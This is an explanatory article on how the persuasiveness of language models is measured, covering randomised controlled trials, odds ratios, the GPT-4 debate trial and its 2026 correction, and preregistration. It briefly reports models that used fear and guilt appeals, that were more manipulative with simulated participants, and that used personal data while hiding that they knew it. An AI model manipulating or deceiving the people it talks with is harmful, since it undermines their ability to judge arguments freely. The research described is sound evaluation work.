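# Measuring how persuasive language models are: preregistered randomised trials and odds ratios of opinion change

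## What does a persuasion trial measure?

A persuasion trial is an experiment that tests whether a message or conversation changes what people think. Researchers choose a proposition, such as "the city should ban cars from its centre", and ask each participant, called a persuadee, how far they agree with it. Some participants then hear from a persuader, the party that argues for one side, while others spend the time on something unrelated. Everyone rates the proposition again, and the researchers compare the groups. In recent trials the persuader is often a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that writes replies to what a user types.

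*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), an early trial in which people debated with GPT-4, defines persuasion as altering someone's belief, position or opinion on a specific matter. Under this definition, a chat persuades someone only if it causes the change. If a woman changes her mind about cars during a chat because she remembers last week's traffic jam, the chat has not persuaded her.

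Writers disagree about which means of influence count as persuasion. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) reserves the word for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and distinguishes it from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion. Ratings taken before and after a conversation measure how much someone's opinion changed but not how the persuader changed it, so they cannot show whether manipulation was involved. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their outcome "persuasive efficacy", and separately count manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in the transcripts.

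### Why a change in one group is not enough

Suppose 100 people talk to a chatbot about a claim concerning cars in the city centre, and their average agreement with it goes up. The chatbot may have caused the rise, but opinions also drift, especially if the news covers the subject that week. People read a question more carefully the second time, and some correct a hasty first answer. Others guess what the study is about and give the answers they think the researchers want. In *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said that some participants in its own experiment may have reported larger shifts in order to seem persuadable. It also described an opposite bias, anchoring, in which people stay close to their first rating and so hide part of a real change.

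As a control, Anthropic had some participants read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water. Their ratings hardly changed, which is evidence against careless clicking as the cause of the shifts on other claims. It is weaker evidence against politeness, because someone who would change a rating on the ethics of space exploration to please a researcher may still refuse to doubt that water freezes at 0°C.

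Most later trials use a control conversation, in which people chat with an AI on a neutral subject. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the control group talked with ChatGPT-4o about something non-political. In a trial of a chatbot built to argue people out of conspiracy theories, the control group discussed whether cats or dogs make better companions (New Atlas, *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*). Control participants also type for a while and answer the same question twice, so drift and re-reading affect them as much as the treated group. It is harder to make the groups equally likely to guess the study's purpose, because someone who has just heard ten minutes of argument about a policy has a better idea of what the researchers hope to see than someone who has been discussing cats.

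### An invented trial of 200 people

In a hypothetical trial of 200 people, each person first says whether they agree with the proposition about cars. A computer then randomly assigns 100 of them to a conversation with a persuasive model (the treatment group) and 100 to a chat about pets (the control group). If people chose their own group, the results could be skewed, because those curious enough to pick the argument may also be the most open to changing their minds. Random assignment balances such traits between the groups on average, including traits that nobody thought to measure.

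Suppose that 35 of the 100 people in each group agreed at the start, and that afterwards 55 agreed in the treatment group and 40 in the control group. The treatment group gained 20 supporters, but the control group gained 5 even though it heard nothing about cars. The treatment effect is the average difference in outcome caused by assignment to one condition rather than another. The estimate here is 55% minus 40%, or 15 percentage points.

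A persuasion trial always measures an effect relative to a control group. The control group in Akbulut and colleagues' trial read information cards that favoured one side, so the results show what a conversation adds to slanted reading. A comparison with a chat about pets would probably have given larger numbers. The effect is also an average, so we can't tell from the 15 points which people the model persuaded or whether it pushed a few the other way.

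A different random draw from the same 200 people would have given a somewhat different figure. The standard error expresses how much the estimate would typically vary:

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 100 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 100) ≈ 0.070, or 7.0 percentage points.

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, here from 1.3 to 28.7 points. If researchers repeated the trial many times and built an interval this way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. The data are compatible with an effect of 2 points or 28, because a trial with 200 people is too small to estimate the effect precisely.

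A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this wide, in either direction, if the conversation had no effect. The usual test for two proportions gives about 0.03. Fisher's exact test, which counts every way the 95 people who ended up agreeing could have been split between the two groups, gives just under 0.05. Many researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so in a close case the choice of test can determine whether the result counts as significant. That is one reason to name the test in a preregistration, a dated public record of the hypotheses, design and analysis. The p-value of 0.03 is not the probability that the model is unpersuasive, and it doesn't measure the size of the effect.

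Larger trials give narrower confidence intervals. Hackenburg and colleagues found that their AI persuaders moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public on a 0 to 100 scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.7 to 9.7 and a p-value below 0.001. They also coached a group of elite debaters and measured an improvement of 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5 and a p-value of 0.20. That interval includes both zero and an improvement of 2 points, so the coaching may have done nothing, but the result doesn't prove that it was useless.

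### Convincing texts, changed opinions and actions

People use "persuasive" to describe at least three outcomes: how convincing readers rate a text, how much their opinions change, and what they do afterwards.

Ratings of the text are the cheapest measure to collect and the most doubtful. The National Communication Association, a US society of communication scholars, has pointed out that people who already believe a message may rate it favourably for that reason, in which case the rating measures prior agreement. However, a 2007 meta-analysis, *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and attitude across 40 cases, and took this as support for using such ratings to test campaign messages.

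A correlation of that kind can arise even when the ratings are useless for choosing between messages. Suppose that, among the readers of each of two leaflets, those who find their leaflet more convincing also end up more favourable to its cause. The correlation is positive, but leaflet A can still have the higher average rating and leave its readers less favourable than leaflet B leaves its own. Finding out which leaflet is more persuasive therefore requires measuring how much readers' opinions change.

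A trial's result can also depend on whether it measures opinions or actions. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. Models could shift belief substantially in both directions, and neither direction was consistently more persuasive on average. Participants rated the model that promoted the theory as more informative and more collaborative. But when participants wrote mock social media posts, the conversations that debunked the theory had a large positive effect on what they wrote, while those that promoted it had little effect.

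*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of attitudes with behaviour. In two experiments, models tried to get people in the UK to sign real petitions, which required entering a name and email address on a separate website. The first experiment tested 15 versions of the treatment, which combined different models with different instructions. The versions that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. In the second experiment, which compared eight persuasion strategies, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points over a control chat, and the same correlation was 0.18. Neither correlation was distinguishable from zero. Supplying information about the issue was among the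 best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points.

With only 15 versions, a correlation of 0.05 is, by the standard formula, compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5, and noise in each version's estimated effect biases the estimate towards zero. The two experiments therefore do not show that attitudes and actions are unrelated, but they do cast doubt on the assumption that a ranking of models or prompts by opinion change will also hold for their effects on behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues found a similar gap in their health tasks, where beliefs about two food supplements differed significantly between the groups, but willingness to consult an adviser or to spend a bonus on a trial pack did not.

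### Why not let a model rate the arguments?

In 2024 Anthropic tried using language models to score arguments, which they can do in seconds, whereas recruiting thousands of people is slow and expensive. The models' scores did not correlate well with human judgements. Anthropic suggested that models may favour their own writing or agree too readily with whatever argument they are given.

Newer models still judge poorly which replies change people's minds. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models on 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite challenges and mark any reply that changed their view. One reply in each pair had earned the mark and the other had not. Each model played the original poster and judged each reply. Agreement between the models and the real posters, measured by Cohen's kappa,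 ranged from 0.079 to 0.178, with GPT-5.5 the highest. Kappa is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The models were wrong in 41% to 46% of cases, while random guessing would be wrong in 50%.

The errors were also systematic. People responded better to replies that brought in new material, whereas the models' judgements favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. Those judgements matched one another considerably more than they matched the humans', so polling several models would not cancel the error.

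The human data must account for part of the disagreement. *Can we predict persuasiveness better than Anthropic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that each argument in Anthropic's data had only three human ratings, nearly all from different people, and questions whether the raters would agree with each other. The same doubt applies to ChangeMyView, where each mark records a single poster's reaction. A trial avoids this problem by averaging over hundreds of people. However good a model judge becomes, human results are still needed to show that its scores can be trusted.

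Simulated participants pose another problem because they change the conversation. When Akbulut and colleagues tested their persuasive model on simulated participants, it used manipulative tactics more often than it had with real people.

### Rating scales and odds

Trials mostly record agreement on one of two scales. Salvi and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 5, with 3 as the neutral point. People can answer it quickly, but someone whose view softens slightly may have to pick the same number again, and the step from 1 to 2 may not mean as much as the step from 3 to 4. The other common scale runs from 0 to 100 and can record smaller changes. Simon, summarising a UK trial with more than 42,000 participants, gives the average shift as around 10 points on such a scale. This does not mean that 10 in every 100 people changed sides, since the average would be the same if everyone moved by 10 points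 or if a fifth of them moved by 50 and the rest not at all.

Researchers can also cut a scale in two and count the people on each side, which brings back the invented trial:

| Group | Agree | Do not agree |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 40 | 60 |
| Treatment | 55 | 45 |

The probability of agreeing is the number of people who agree divided by the number in the group. It is 0.40 in the control group and 0.55 in the treatment group. The odds of agreeing are the probability of agreeing divided by the probability of not agreeing, so odds of 1 mean an even chance. The odds are 0.40 / 0.60, or 0.67, in the control group and 0.55 / 0.45, or 1.22, in the treatment group.

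The odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in the other: (55 / 45) / (40 / 60) = 1.83. A value of 1 means no difference between the groups, as 0 does for a difference in percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for this table runs from about 1.05 to 3.21, which just excludes 1. The conversation raised the odds of agreement by 83%, although the share of people who agreed rose by only 15 percentage points. Salvi and colleagues reported their main result as a rise of more than 80% in the odds of increased agreement, estimated with a regression that uses all five steps of the scale.

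### Who runs these trials

Universities run many of these trials, often with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute concluded that the techniques that make models more persuasive also make them less accurate, and on that basis it argues for robust evaluation standards and more openness about how developers train models. Developers also run their own trials before and after release. Google DeepMind included results from Akbulut and colleagues in the model card and safety report for Gemini 3 Pro, which describe the model's capabilities and risks. Regulators have an interest too, because Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative techniques when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Ethics boards would not let researchers inflict such harm on volunteers, so the trials measure shifted ratings, signatures and small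 donations, and regulators have to judge how much these reveal about the risk of significant harm.

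## How did the GPT-4 debate trial work, and what did it find?

Between December 2023 and April 2024, 900 people in the United States held short online debates with either another person or GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported the results in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025). Some figures differ slightly from those in their March 2024 working paper because only 820 people had taken part by then. In September 2026 they corrected one of the article's main comparisons.

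The trial used gpt-4-0613, a version of GPT-4 that newer systems have overtaken. GPT-4's opponents were ordinary members of the public. In 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues found that, in text, AI systems reliably out-persuaded expert humans, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The GPT-4 trial's results are a poor guide to what current models can do, but its researchers published their topics, prompts and data, so others can follow the method closely.

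### From the survey to the debriefing

Participants were adults living in the US who signed up through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each could debate only once, so that nobody had an advantage from practice. They received US$3.15, and the median session took 16 minutes.

Each person first filled in a survey on gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Every five minutes, the website randomly assigned everyone who had finished the survey to a type of opponent and matched them. It also randomly chose a topic, such as "Should students have to wear school uniforms?", and which side each debater would argue.

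The debate itself had four timed stages:

1. Screening (1 minute): participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 and stated how much they had thought about it before. They did not yet know which side they would argue.
2. Opening (4 minutes): they set out their main arguments for their assigned side.
3. Rebuttal (3 minutes): they responded to their opponent's arguments.
4. Conclusion (3 minutes): they answered the rebuttal or restated their case.

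After the debate, participants rated the proposition again and guessed whether their opponent had been a human or an AI. The researchers then told them which it was.

Participants gave their first rating before they knew which side they would argue, so they could not adjust it to suit their role. The trial was unusual because every participant both tried to persuade and faced an opponent trying to persuade them. In many persuasion trials, one party argues and the other mostly listens or asks questions. The researchers told participants to be as persuasive as possible, and they spent ten minutes defending one side while their opponent defended the other. By chance, about half would have had to argue against the side they leaned towards, while their opponent defended the view they already held.

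In a short prompt, the researchers asked GPT-4 to pretend to be in an online debate, named the topic and its side, and limited it to one or two sentences per stage. For the rebuttal and conclusion, they added what the opponent had just written. In the personalised version, they also listed the opponent's six survey answers and marked political orientation as important. They told GPT-4 to use these answers to choose more convincing arguments without revealing that it knew them. Reason, a US magazine, describes a debate in which GPT-4 had to defend a universal basic income against a middle-aged white Republican man. GPT-4 emphasised that the policy would boost economic growth.

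The limit of one or two sentences may have held GPT-4 back, and the humans in the trial wrote longer texts than it did. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the advantage of newer systems to how much information they can supply quickly. They found that coached experts could match an AI that had to reply at human speed and length.

### How 60 topics became 30

Salvi and colleagues started with 60 candidate topics from debating websites and lists of practice topics, and kept to broad questions that anyone could argue either way without research. If nearly everyone already agrees with a proposition, a debater arguing for it has little room to increase agreement, and a technical question may leave people with nothing to write. The researchers left out "Should the US Senate keep the filibuster?" as too technical, and a question about whether humans are the main cause of climate change because it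 required data.

In November 2023 the researchers recruited 60 US residents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, another website for paid online tasks, to rate the candidate debate topics. Twenty people rated each topic from 1 to 5 on how much they agreed with it, how much they knew about it and how easy it would be to debate. To catch careless raters, the researchers included the question "Should people work twenty months per year?" and excluded anyone who did not disagree.

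They then calculated two scores from the agreement ratings. The first, which they call unanimousness, is the gap between the number of people who agreed and the number who disagreed:

U = | number rating above 3 − number rating below 3 |

The second, strength, is the average distance from the neutral point:

S = average of | 3 − rating |

Unanimousness and strength can differ a great deal. If ten people strongly agree with a proposition and ten strongly disagree, its unanimousness is 0 and its strength is 2, the maximum. If all 20 people mildly agree, its unanimousness is 20 but its strength is only 1.

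The researchers dropped the 10 topics with the highest unanimousness, and then the 20 that raters considered hardest to debate. They sorted the remaining 30 by strength into three clusters of 10. They didn't use the knowledge ratings to select topics, but later used them to study who changes their mind.

Some of the clusters look odd. "Should abortion be legal?" and "Should the death penalty be legal?" were in the low-strength cluster, together with a question about whether to keep the penny, while school uniforms and arts education were in the high-strength cluster. With 20 raters per topic, chance can easily move a topic up or down the ranking. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.7, each topic's average has a standard error of about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 2. Salvi and colleagues found that the clusters correlated very poorly with how strongly the debate participants felt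 about the topics.

### Why 900 participants gave 750 observations

The design crosses two types of opponent (human or GPT-4) with two levels of information (with or without the participant's survey answers) and three clusters of topics. The researchers ran 50 debates in each of the 12 resulting conditions, or 600 in all. Each topic came up in exactly 5 debates for each combination of opponent and information, so a difference between opponents can't be due to one of them getting easier topics.

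A debate between two humans uses two participants, while a debate with GPT-4 uses one:

| Opponent | Debates | Participants | Observations analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 150 | 300 | 300 |
| Human with personal data | 150 | 300 | 150 |
| GPT-4 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| GPT-4 with personal data | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Total | 600 | 900 | 750 |

The missing 150 observations come from the debates between humans in which only one person could see the other's survey answers. The researchers analysed only the opinion of the person whose answers were visible, since that person was in the same position as someone debating personalised GPT-4. In ordinary debates between humans, neither person saw the other's answers, so both opinions counted. Because two people who debate each other may influence each other's ratings, the researchers calculated standard errors that allow for this.

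The 600 debates exclude 33 that the researchers rejected and reran with new participants. In 20 of these, they found signs of plagiarism or of a human participant using a language model, which would have made a debate between humans more like a debate with an AI. In the other 13, someone had submitted empty, nonsensical or incomplete answers.

### How did GPT-4 compare with human debaters?

Salvi and colleagues recoded the ratings so that a higher number always meant closer to the opponent's side. They used a regression for ordered scales to estimate how each type of opponent changed the odds of a higher rating after the debate. The comparison group debated a human who had no personal data about them.

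| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | below 0.01 |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 0.30 |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 0.38 |

Only the first of these differences is statistically significant, and its interval is wide, so the data fit a modest advantage of 26% about as well as one of 160%. The researchers also express this difference as personalised GPT-4 being more persuasive "64.4% of the time", a figure that leaves out ties.

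The trial was too small to tell whether GPT-4 without personal data was somewhat worse than a typical person at this task, about equal or clearly better. The authors describe it as on par with humans, but the interval ran from 16% lower odds to 77% higher.

To make the main result easier to picture, the researchers also ran an ordinary linear regression on the change in ratings. People who debated personalised GPT-4 moved 0.36 points further towards their opponent than people who debated a human, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.60. The researchers prefer the first analysis because the linear regression treats the steps of the scale as equally wide. Still, the difference is about a third of a step, which is smaller than most readers would expect from "81.2% higher odds".

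### Did the personal data make the difference?

To tell whether personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive, we have to compare the versions with and without the data directly. In the table, only the version with the data beat humans by a statistically significant margin, but two similar results can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold.

The 2025 article reported this comparison as significant, with a p-value of 0.04 that had also appeared in the working paper. That p-value resulted from a calculation error. In an *Author Correction* of 3 September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) gave the correct estimate: the odds were 48.7% higher with personal data than without (95% interval −2.9% to +127.6%, p = 0.07). They withdrew the statement that personalised GPT-4 strongly outperformed the plain version, and wrote that this comparison alone cannot establish that personalisation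 helps. They attributed the result to the small number of people per condition. The headline figure of 81.2% did not change.

A p-value of 0.07 is still mild evidence that personalisation makes a language model more persuasive, and an increase of 48.7% would be large if it were real. But the trial's authors have retracted this result, so it isn't proof that a model becomes more persuasive once it knows your age and politics.

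The claim that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than humans did remains in the corrected article. Testing this requires comparing the data's effect for GPT-4 with its effect for human debaters. The odds ratio for having the data versus not having it is 1.487 for GPT-4 and 0.843 for humans, and dividing the first by the second gives 1.76. A rough calculation from the published intervals, treating the two comparisons as independent, gives a 95% interval of about 1.0 to 3.1, right at the border of significance. Part of the difference also comes from the humans' apparent decline when they had the data. They had to read and use the survey answers within the same few minutes as everyone else, so the trial may have measured how fast they could absorb a profile more than how well they could use one.

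It also isn't clear how GPT-4 would have used the data. Salvi and colleagues compared the wording of the debates and found no meaningful difference between the two versions of the model in features such as tone, pronouns or analytical language. Both versions wrote more analytically than humans, who told more stories and expressed more support and trust. The researchers suspect that the personalised model raised different issues, as in the example about basic income, but they call the mechanism an open question.

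Other trials from the same period are inconclusive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 estimates from seven studies that compared models with humans. The GPT-4 debate trial was the only one of the seven to use personalisation. On average, the meta-analysis found almost no difference between models and humans (0.02 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.09). Results varied considerably between studies, so this average does not describe a typical study. It also does not describe current systems, because the newest model tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

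### People mostly hardened less

In most of the debates, people did not end up closer to their opponent's view than they had been at the start. The figures so far don't show this because they compare one opponent with another.

In the working paper's data, people who debated a human moved an average of 0.22 points away from their opponent's position. People who debated plain GPT-4 or a human with personal data also moved away on average, while those who debated personalised GPT-4 moved 0.14 points towards its position. The main comparison is between personalised GPT-4 and humans without personal data. Both groups had already reached their full size of 150 debates, and the gap between them, 0.14 − (−0.22) = 0.36, matches the linear estimate in the final article.

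About three fifths of that gap comes from people not hardening their opinions, and the rest comes from movement towards the opponent. However, people who debated personalised GPT-4 may not have moved towards it on average. Their changes in opinion had a standard deviation of 1.18, so the standard error of the average is 1.18 / √150 ≈ 0.10, and the 95% interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.33, which includes zero.

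Salvi and colleagues suggest that people persuaded themselves. Participants wrote out arguments for their assigned side before they read their opponent's, and earlier research has found that expressing a view can strengthen it. Someone lukewarm about school uniforms may come up with three decent reasons for them and end up more in favour.

If this is right, the raw averages do not measure how persuasive either opponent was. If writing and defending a case moves people 0.5 points towards their own side, then human opponents pulled them back by 0.28 points and personalised GPT-4 by 0.64. If it moves them only 0.1 points, then human opponents pushed them a further 0.12 points towards their own side, while GPT-4 pulled them back by 0.24. The gap between the two opponents is 0.36 points in either case, so the comparison remains valid. The trial had no control group who wrote arguments without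 facing an opponent, so its results cannot be used to choose between these accounts.

The result may apply differently elsewhere, because people who ask a chatbot about a policy usually haven't just spent several minutes writing in defence of the other side, as these debaters had. GPT-4 might move such people more than it moved the debaters, because there is less self-persuasion to overcome. Alternatively, its advantage over a human might shrink if it came largely from stopping people from becoming more committed to their side. The trial cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

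### Topics and people

When Salvi and colleagues analysed each cluster of topics separately, the effect of personalised GPT-4 remained strong for the low- and medium-strength topics. For the high-strength topics it was +64.2%, with an interval from −14.7% to +216.1% and a p-value of 0.14. This is weak evidence that GPT-4 fails when people hold strong views, because the estimate is not far below the overall 81.2% and each cluster contains only 250 observations. In the analysis the researchers had originally planned, which left out the humans with personal data, the effect was significant in all three clusters. The low-strength cluster also includes the abortion question, which is another reason not to make much of the differences between clusters.

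Participants' own ratings before their debates were more informative. The working paper by Salvi and colleagues examined who changed their rating at all, in either direction. People with a moderate opinion (2 or 4) had 73% higher odds of changing their rating than people who started neutral. Those with a strong opinion (1 or 5) changed about as often as neutral people, although they could move in only one direction. People were also less likely to change their rating on topics that the earlier raters had said they knew well.

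Political affiliation was the only demographic variable that showed a significant association. Republicans had 60% higher odds than Democrats of agreeing more with their opponent, with an interval from 6% to 141%. This may be a coincidence, because the regression contained 25 demographic comparisons, and at a threshold of 0.05 about one in 20 will look significant when there is no real association.

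### Did people know they were debating an AI?

About three quarters of those who debated GPT-4 correctly guessed that it was an AI. Those who debated a human were right only 52.0% of the time, no better than chance. They often mistook their opponent for an AI, perhaps because the experiment had made them aware of the possibility.

People who thought they had debated an AI moved more towards their opponent's position than people who thought they had debated a human (37.4% higher odds, with an interval from 3.0% to 83.3%). Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to concede a point when they don't think they are losing to a human. Alternatively, people may have guessed that their opponent was an AI because they found the arguments impressive. They guessed after the debate, so we can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

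The question matters because GPT-4's advantage might come from people's attitudes to machines rather than from its arguments. When the researchers added the guesses to their regression, the effect of personalised GPT-4 fell only a little, from +81.2% to +70.2%, and remained significant. They conclude that perceptions of the opponent do not explain the result. This evidence is reasonable but not decisive, because if strong arguments cause both the change of opinion and the suspicion of an AI, comparing people with the same guess removes some of the effect the trial was meant to measure. A better test would be to tell a random half of participants in advance whether their opponent is a human or GPT-4, and the researchers suggest studying what happens when people know this from the start.

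### Limits of the trial

The trial assigned sides at random, so many human debaters had to defend views they did not hold, which may have weakened their arguments. GPT-4 will write a fluent case for either side. If so, GPT-4's advantage would be partly an artefact of the random assignment.

Salvi and colleagues checked in two ways whether the result arose because some human opponents argued for a side they didn't believe in. They first added the opponent's own prior opinion to the regression, and it made no significant difference (p = 0.22). They then kept only the debates in which opponents argued for a side they already favoured. If insincere humans had produced the original result, removing them should have shrunk the advantage of personalised GPT-4, but the estimate rose from 81.2% to 122.8%. The interval in this smaller sample runs from 6.2% to 367.3%, so the advantage could still be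 well below 81.2%.

Time pressure is harder to rule out. People had three or four minutes to think of an argument and type it, while a model needs only seconds to produce a sentence or two. The authors acknowledge that the limits may have made humans less creative and less persuasive, particularly those who also had a profile to read. The same people might have done better against GPT-4 with more time, but the trial did not measure how much better.

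The format was also artificial. The debaters were anonymous strangers who followed a fixed sequence of stages. On social media, people choose what to argue about, can leave when they get bored, and often know something about the person they are talking to. The authors describe the trial as a proof of concept for this reason, and leave open how persuasive GPT-4 would be in other settings.

Finally, the participants were people who take online studies for money and knew they were in an experiment. They were younger than American adults in general, and only 4.8% were 65 or over. This affects both sides of the comparison, because the human debaters GPT-4 was compared with came from the same pool as the people being persuaded.

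## What should be fixed before the data come in?

Suppose the trial about cars in the city centre had given a less clear result. Afterwards, 45 of the 100 people who talked with the persuasive model rate their agreement at 4 or 5 out of 5, compared with 40 of the 100 who chatted about pets (p = 0.47). The analyst then counts only the people who chose 5, and finds 21 in the treatment group and 10 in the control group (p = 0.03). She could now report, with correct figures, that the conversation doubled the number of people who strongly agree.

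However, she had many other chances to find a significant result. She could have cut the scale at any of four points, or counted petition signatures instead, which makes five outcomes. She could have kept everyone or dropped people who wrote fewer than 20 words. She could have analysed the whole sample, or only women, men, people under 40 or people over 40. That makes 5 × 2 × 5 = 50 possible analyses. If the conversation had no effect, about 5% of them, or 2.5 on average, would still come out significant, and these results are called false positives.

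If the tests are independent of each other, the chance of at least one false positive among k tests is 1 − 0.95^k:

| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

Tests on the same 200 people overlap, so the real chance is usually lower than in the table, but it is still well above 5%. The analyst doesn't have to run all 50 tests to have this problem. If she looks at the data first and then runs only the test that seems most natural, the results have already influenced her choice, though she may be acting in good faith.

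Preregistration removes this freedom, or at least lets readers see when someone has used it. If the analyst had registered "a rating of 4 or 5" as her outcome, she could still mention the jump in strong agreement, but readers would know that she found it by searching the data.

### What to write down

A registration that says "we will test whether the chatbot changes attitudes" rules out almost nothing. To limit the choices above, researchers have to be specific enough that a stranger could run the analysis. For the trial about cars, they might write:

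| Decision | Entry |
|---|---|
| Conditions | Persuasive conversation or pet chat, with equal probability |
| Primary outcome and coding | Agreement after the conversation, from 1 to 5, where 5 is closest to the model's side |
| Regression model | A regression for ordered ratings, with group and first rating as predictors |
| Contrast | Persuasive conversation compared with pet chat, in the whole sample |
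| Exclusions | People who fail an attention check before assignment, and nobody afterwards |
| Sample size | 1,000 per group, enough to detect an odds ratio of 1.25 |
| Stopping rule | Stop at 2,000 completed ratings, with no test before then |
| Multiple tests | One confirmatory test at 5%, and everything else labelled exploratory |

A registration should state how the outcome will be coded, which is easy to overlook. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested whether people change their minds less if a warning tells them that someone can instruct a chatbot to persuade them. The model usually argued against the participant's existing view, so a plain average of the changes in ratings would have mixed increases with decreases. The researchers registered that they would reverse the 0 to 100 scale whenever the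 model argued for less agreement. In their first study, the primary outcome was the average of five answers about housing, one of which was a choice between two charities, scored as 0 or 100. Without a registration, they could have dropped the charity question afterwards or reported it alone.

They also account for everyone they recruited. Of 2,361 people in the first study, 312 failed the registered attention and bot checks, 36 dropped out before random assignment and 21 after it, so 1,992 remained.

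The main result of a preregistered study can come from an analysis that was not preregistered. Orchinik and Rand report that warnings reduced opinion change by 48.1%, a figure from a meta-analysis of their two studies, but their list of preregistered analyses contains only the separate regressions. In those regressions, the same general warning reduced opinion change by 1.81 points in the first study (p = 0.001) and by 3.23 points in the second (p = 0.053), so one registered test was clear and the other borderline. The researchers also state that they have run no other studies of such warnings in political persuasion. This is useful because a team that registers ten studies and publishes only the two that worked can mislead readers even if it followed the plans for both.

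### When to stop

Suppose researchers test their results after every 500 participants, up to 2,000, and stop as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. If the conversation has no effect, they will still report one about 13% of the time, because each of the four tests can give a false positive. They can avoid this by testing only once, at a fixed sample size, or by requiring a smaller p-value at each test. They can also stop early only if the trial looks unlikely to find an effect.

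Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) took this last approach in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*. They first measured the political positions that 43 models express, then tested whether talking with such models moves American voters. Each participant considered one policy proposal on each of four topics: gun control, immigration, police and taxes. For each topic, a computer assigned the participant to one of six conditions. In four, the participant talked with a model that leaned either conservative or liberal on the topic. The researchers had told this model either to argue its side (explicit) or only to stay on topic and behave naturally (base). In the fifth, a neutral model presented both sides, and in the sixth there was no conversation. Conversations lasted three minutes, and participants then chose to support or oppose the proposal. They had not stated an opinion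 beforehand, so the results rest entirely on comparisons between conditions.

The researchers' main question was whether base models persuade, since this is closest to everyday use. They planned to recruit up to 2,000 people in waves of 500, and to stop early only if the conditional power for this question fell below 0.20. Conditional power is the probability that the final result will be significant, given the data so far and an assumption about the data still to come.

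At the check after 1,500 people, conditional power was 0.000 assuming the trend continued, and recruitment stopped. I roughly calculate from the published interval that conditional power would have been below 10% even if the remaining participants had shown the smallest effect the researchers considered meaningful. Stopping for futility cannot create a false positive for the question that triggers it, because the researchers never stop early to declare success, so they used the ordinary 5% threshold in the final analysis.

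### What the held-out sample showed

Aldahoul and colleagues had already run a pilot, which suggested what to expect. Researchers cannot test a pattern on the same people in whom they noticed it, because those people's data already contain it. The team therefore registered a cutoff date and used only data collected after it for their confirmatory tests. They excluded 45 people who triggered a hidden check for pasting in an outside chatbot and 15 who failed checks for careless answering, which left 1,523 participants and 6,072 answers.

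| Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models that leaned to one side | 1.48 | 1.28 to 1.72 | below 0.0001 |
| Base models | 0.98 | 0.82 to 1.17 | 0.83 |
| Explicit relative to base | 3.36 | 2.46 to 4.61 | below 0.0001 |

The first two odds ratios compare people who talked with a conservative-leaning model to people who talked with a liberal-leaning one. They combine persuasion in both directions, so 3.36 is larger than the effect of one conversation. The third divides the result for explicit models by the result for base models. Compared with the neutral and no-conversation conditions, explicit conservative models raised the odds of a conservative answer by a factor of 2.16. Explicit liberal models multiplied those odds by 0.65, equivalent to raising the odds of a liberal answer by a factor of 1.54.

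Telling a model to argue its side added 10.6 percentage points to its average effect, and the pooled effect of all the models was 3.5 points. The pooled result confirms a registered hypothesis, but it averages a large effect and one close to zero. The researchers assigned more people to base models to learn more about them. A different mix of conditions would have changed the pooled figure, so it doesn't measure how persuasive language models are in general.

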